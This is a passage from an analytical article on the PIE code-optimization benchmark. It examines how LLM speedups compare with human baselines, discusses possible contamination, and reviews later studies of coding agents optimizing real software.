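The human average also excludes revisions that missed PIE's 10% threshold, whereas the model's average counts its failures as 1×. If, for example, half of all human revisions had missed the threshold and each had counted as 1×, the human average would have been about 2.3× instead of 3.66×. Shypula and colleagues' figure is therefore an average of successful revisions, which makes it harder to beat than the typical revision.

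The same rule also affects the model's score. Every test program was later sped up by its author, so all of them had room for improvement. This applies equally to the model and the human programmers, but a program picked at random from the archive would probably have less room for improvement.

### Against the fastest human submission

The comparison with the fastest humans used 39,129 programs written by the model, about 40 for each test program, and 118,841 accepted human submissions to the same 41 problems. The model's fastest versions averaged a 9.64× speedup, 0.8% higher than the 9.56× average for the fastest human submissions. The paper gives no estimate of error for this difference.

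Such a small difference could come from a single problem, which supplies 481 of the 978 test programs. If the model exactly matched the fastest humans on the other 40 problems, an extra 0.16 in speedup on that problem's programs (9.72× instead of 9.56×, for example) would raise its overall average by 0.08. Another batch of 40 samples might reverse the order, and so might running the programs on a real processor, since the simulator's errors are much larger than 1%.

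The human programs had been accepted by the contest site, while the model's programs had to pass only PIE's own tests. Some of the model's programs were faster because they used smaller arrays, which could fail on larger inputs. If even a few of its fastest programs were wrong in this way, removing them could erase the model's 0.8% lead.

Still, the result is impressive for a model that didn't have the problem statements. If its average was higher than that of the fastest humans, then for at least one problem it wrote a program that ran faster in the simulator than every accepted human submission. And it had fewer programs to choose from overall, an average of about 950 per problem compared with 2,900 from humans. (The largest problem is an exception, since 40 versions of each of its 481 test programs make more than 19,000.)

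We would also expect a near tie if both sides were close to the limit of how fast the programs can run. Every program has to read its input and print an answer, and one that does little else can hardly be made faster. The 9.64× speedup is the best result found so far. The abstract calls it a new upper limit for the dataset, but it doesn't prove that faster programs are impossible.

### How the "best human" figure changed

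The November 2023 version of the paper gave the "best human performance" as 4.06×. By that standard, both the best model and CodeLlama 13B (5.65×) had easily beaten the best humans with eight tries. The April 2024 version put the fastest human submissions at 9.56×, which neither model reached with eight tries. Its abstract compares the 6.86× result only with individual programmers and the 9.64× result with the fastest human submissions.

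Neither the new abstract nor the project's README explains the change. The earlier figure probably came from a narrower set of human programs or a different way of measuring them, since using the fastest submission to every problem should have given a figure close to 9.56×.

As of May 2026, Shypula and colleagues still write in the README that a fine-tuned CodeLlama 13B outperforms "the best human programmer". The model's 5.65× speedup exceeds the earlier human figure of 4.06× but is well below the later figure of 9.56×.

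### Were the contestants trying to write the fastest program?

Human contestants usually have little reason to keep optimizing a program after an online judge first accepts it. If the time limit is two seconds, a correct program that takes 1.5 seconds gets the same verdict as one that takes 0.1.

Many final submissions in the archive are far slower than the best ones. *PerfCoder* rebuilt PIE's training data by pairing each slow program with its author's last submission to the problem. In 12,350 of the 30,649 resulting pairs (40%), the last submission took more than twice as long as the fastest known solution. Those programs come from the training problems, but the gap between 3.66× and 9.56× in the test set also suggests that most people stopped well short of what others achieved.

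PIE's human figures come only from archived submissions, so the 6.86× result doesn't show that the model is better at optimization than a programmer who is trying to optimize. To test that, researchers would have to give experienced programmers the same slow programs, a way to measure running time, and an instruction to make the programs as fast as possible.

But the same-programmer baseline does measure how much people sped up their own code in practice, and much ordinary software also comes from people who stop optimizing once it is fast enough. A model that improves such code is useful even if an expert could do better given a few hours.

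The fastest-human baseline is less affected by incentives because, with thousands of accepted programs per problem, some are likely to be very fast whether or not the programmers cared about speed. This makes it the better test of whether the model can match skilled human work, and the evidence supports a tie between the model and the fastest humans.

### What the model had learned from people

The best model learned to optimize from human revisions, either directly or through synthetic pairs generated by a model trained on them. Its training data drew on unusually good revisions by many programmers, while the human revision it was compared with usually came from one person working on one problem.

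This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because programmers also learn from other people's code, but it does limit what can be concluded about models working without such help. GPT-3.5 reached only a 1.54× speedup with plain instructions, well below the same-programmer baseline.

A more serious possibility is that GPT-3.5's original training data included solutions to the test problems, which PIE's split by problem can't prevent. IBM released CodeNet in 2021, OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training data, and the paper doesn't check for this overlap. Given a slow program, the model might reproduce a fast solution to the same problem from its training data.

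GPT-3.5 did poorly when the researchers simply asked it for a faster program. This is some evidence against memorization, because a model that could readily reproduce fast solutions should have done better. But fine-tuning might have made it better at using solutions it had partly memorized, so the low starting score doesn't rule memorization out. A cleaner test would use problems published after the model's training data was collected.

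Prior exposure to the human programs matters most for the 40-sample result. A model that had memorized the fastest ones would nearly match their speed, and small changes, such as a quicker way to read input, could then put it slightly ahead. A model that worked out the solutions itself could get the same result, and the averages can't distinguish the two cases.

### Later models widened the lead over individual programmers

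The claim that models outperform individual programmers has become stronger since 2024. *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search* recalculated the human baseline on 973 test programs by comparing each slow program with the fastest correct one by the same programmer. The human speedup was 3.63×, almost the same as in the original study. All the model results below are for 32 tries.

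| Model | Instructions only | PIE's retrieval method | Retrieval Augmented Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.31× | 4.43× | 8.03× |
| Qwen3-Coder | 1.73× | 4.23× | 8.70× |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 2.89× | 7.03× | 9.18× |

All three models stayed below the human figure when given plain instructions, even with 32 tries. They all beat it when given examples of human improvements, and the search method more than doubled it. Newer models may have been trained on more contest solutions, or even PIE's public test set, but they still did not beat the programmers when prompted without the examples.

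The researchers timed each program on only five tests. Across the test set, running times on those five had a correlation of 0.89 with times on the full set of tests, so the speedups are probably about right. But five tests are a weaker check of correctness. In one experiment with GPT-4o, the researchers let the search keep the fastest program even if it was incorrect, and it chose an incorrect one in only 5 of 973 cases. This suggests that the speedups rarely came from obviously broken code, but it doesn't rule out errors on rare inputs.

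Later systems also overcame the single-try weakness. With plans from *PerfCoder*, GPT-5 needed only one try to beat the human average, at 4.82×.

It is less clear whether any of these systems has overtaken the fastest humans. DeepSeek's 9.18× speedup is close to the fastest-human baseline of 9.56×, but the two figures come from different sets of tests, and the later study doesn't recalculate that baseline.

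### Evidence from real software

In PIE, the model gets one short program already identified as slow. In a large project, a programmer first has to find the slow part and then change it without breaking anything else. *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search* says its own method will probably be hard to extend to such projects for this reason. It also notes that similar systems are already in use, with programmers checking the results, and cites a 2025 article in *IEEE Micro* by members of the PIE team.

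In *CppPerf*, Ho, Etemadi and Su (2026) collected 347 speed improvements that developers had made to 42 open-source C++ projects. They gave OpenHands, a coding agent running on GPT-5 mini, the old code, the developers' description of the change and the list of files to edit. The agent made essentially the same change as the developers in 47 cases, or 13.5%. It succeeded in 17.5% of the cases that involved one file and 7.4% of those that involved several. In 57.3% of cases, it didn't change the right part of the code. But Ho and colleagues judged the changes by reading them, so a different improvement that was just as fast would not have counted. Only 35 of the 347 cases had an existing test that could show a significant speedup.

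*PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did measure speed, using 1,854 tasks in areas such as data processing, compression and graphics-processor code. Each task has a slow version and an optimized reference. GPT-5 matched or beat the reference in 61.6% of comparable tasks, and the newer GPT-5.4 did so in 51.8%. These percentages appear to count only tasks where the model's code was correct. GPT-5's code was correct on 62% of tasks and GPT-5.4's on 71%. If so, each model matched or beat the reference on a little under 40% of all tasks. Some references were written for the benchmark instead of taken from real projects, so they aren't always the best an expert could do. Both studies appeared in May 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

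*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, October 2026) compared 1,130 performance-related pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents submitted to real projects with 1,130 submitted by people. The two groups used similar techniques, but projects accepted 54.4% of the agents' changes and 73.3% of the humans'. Agents supported their changes with benchmarks less often (46.1% against 57.2%), although the difference had disappeared by the end of the study period. The study did not test whose code ran faster, and the pull requests often lack the data to show this. Even among those with some supporting evidence, only about half in each group included a performance measurement.
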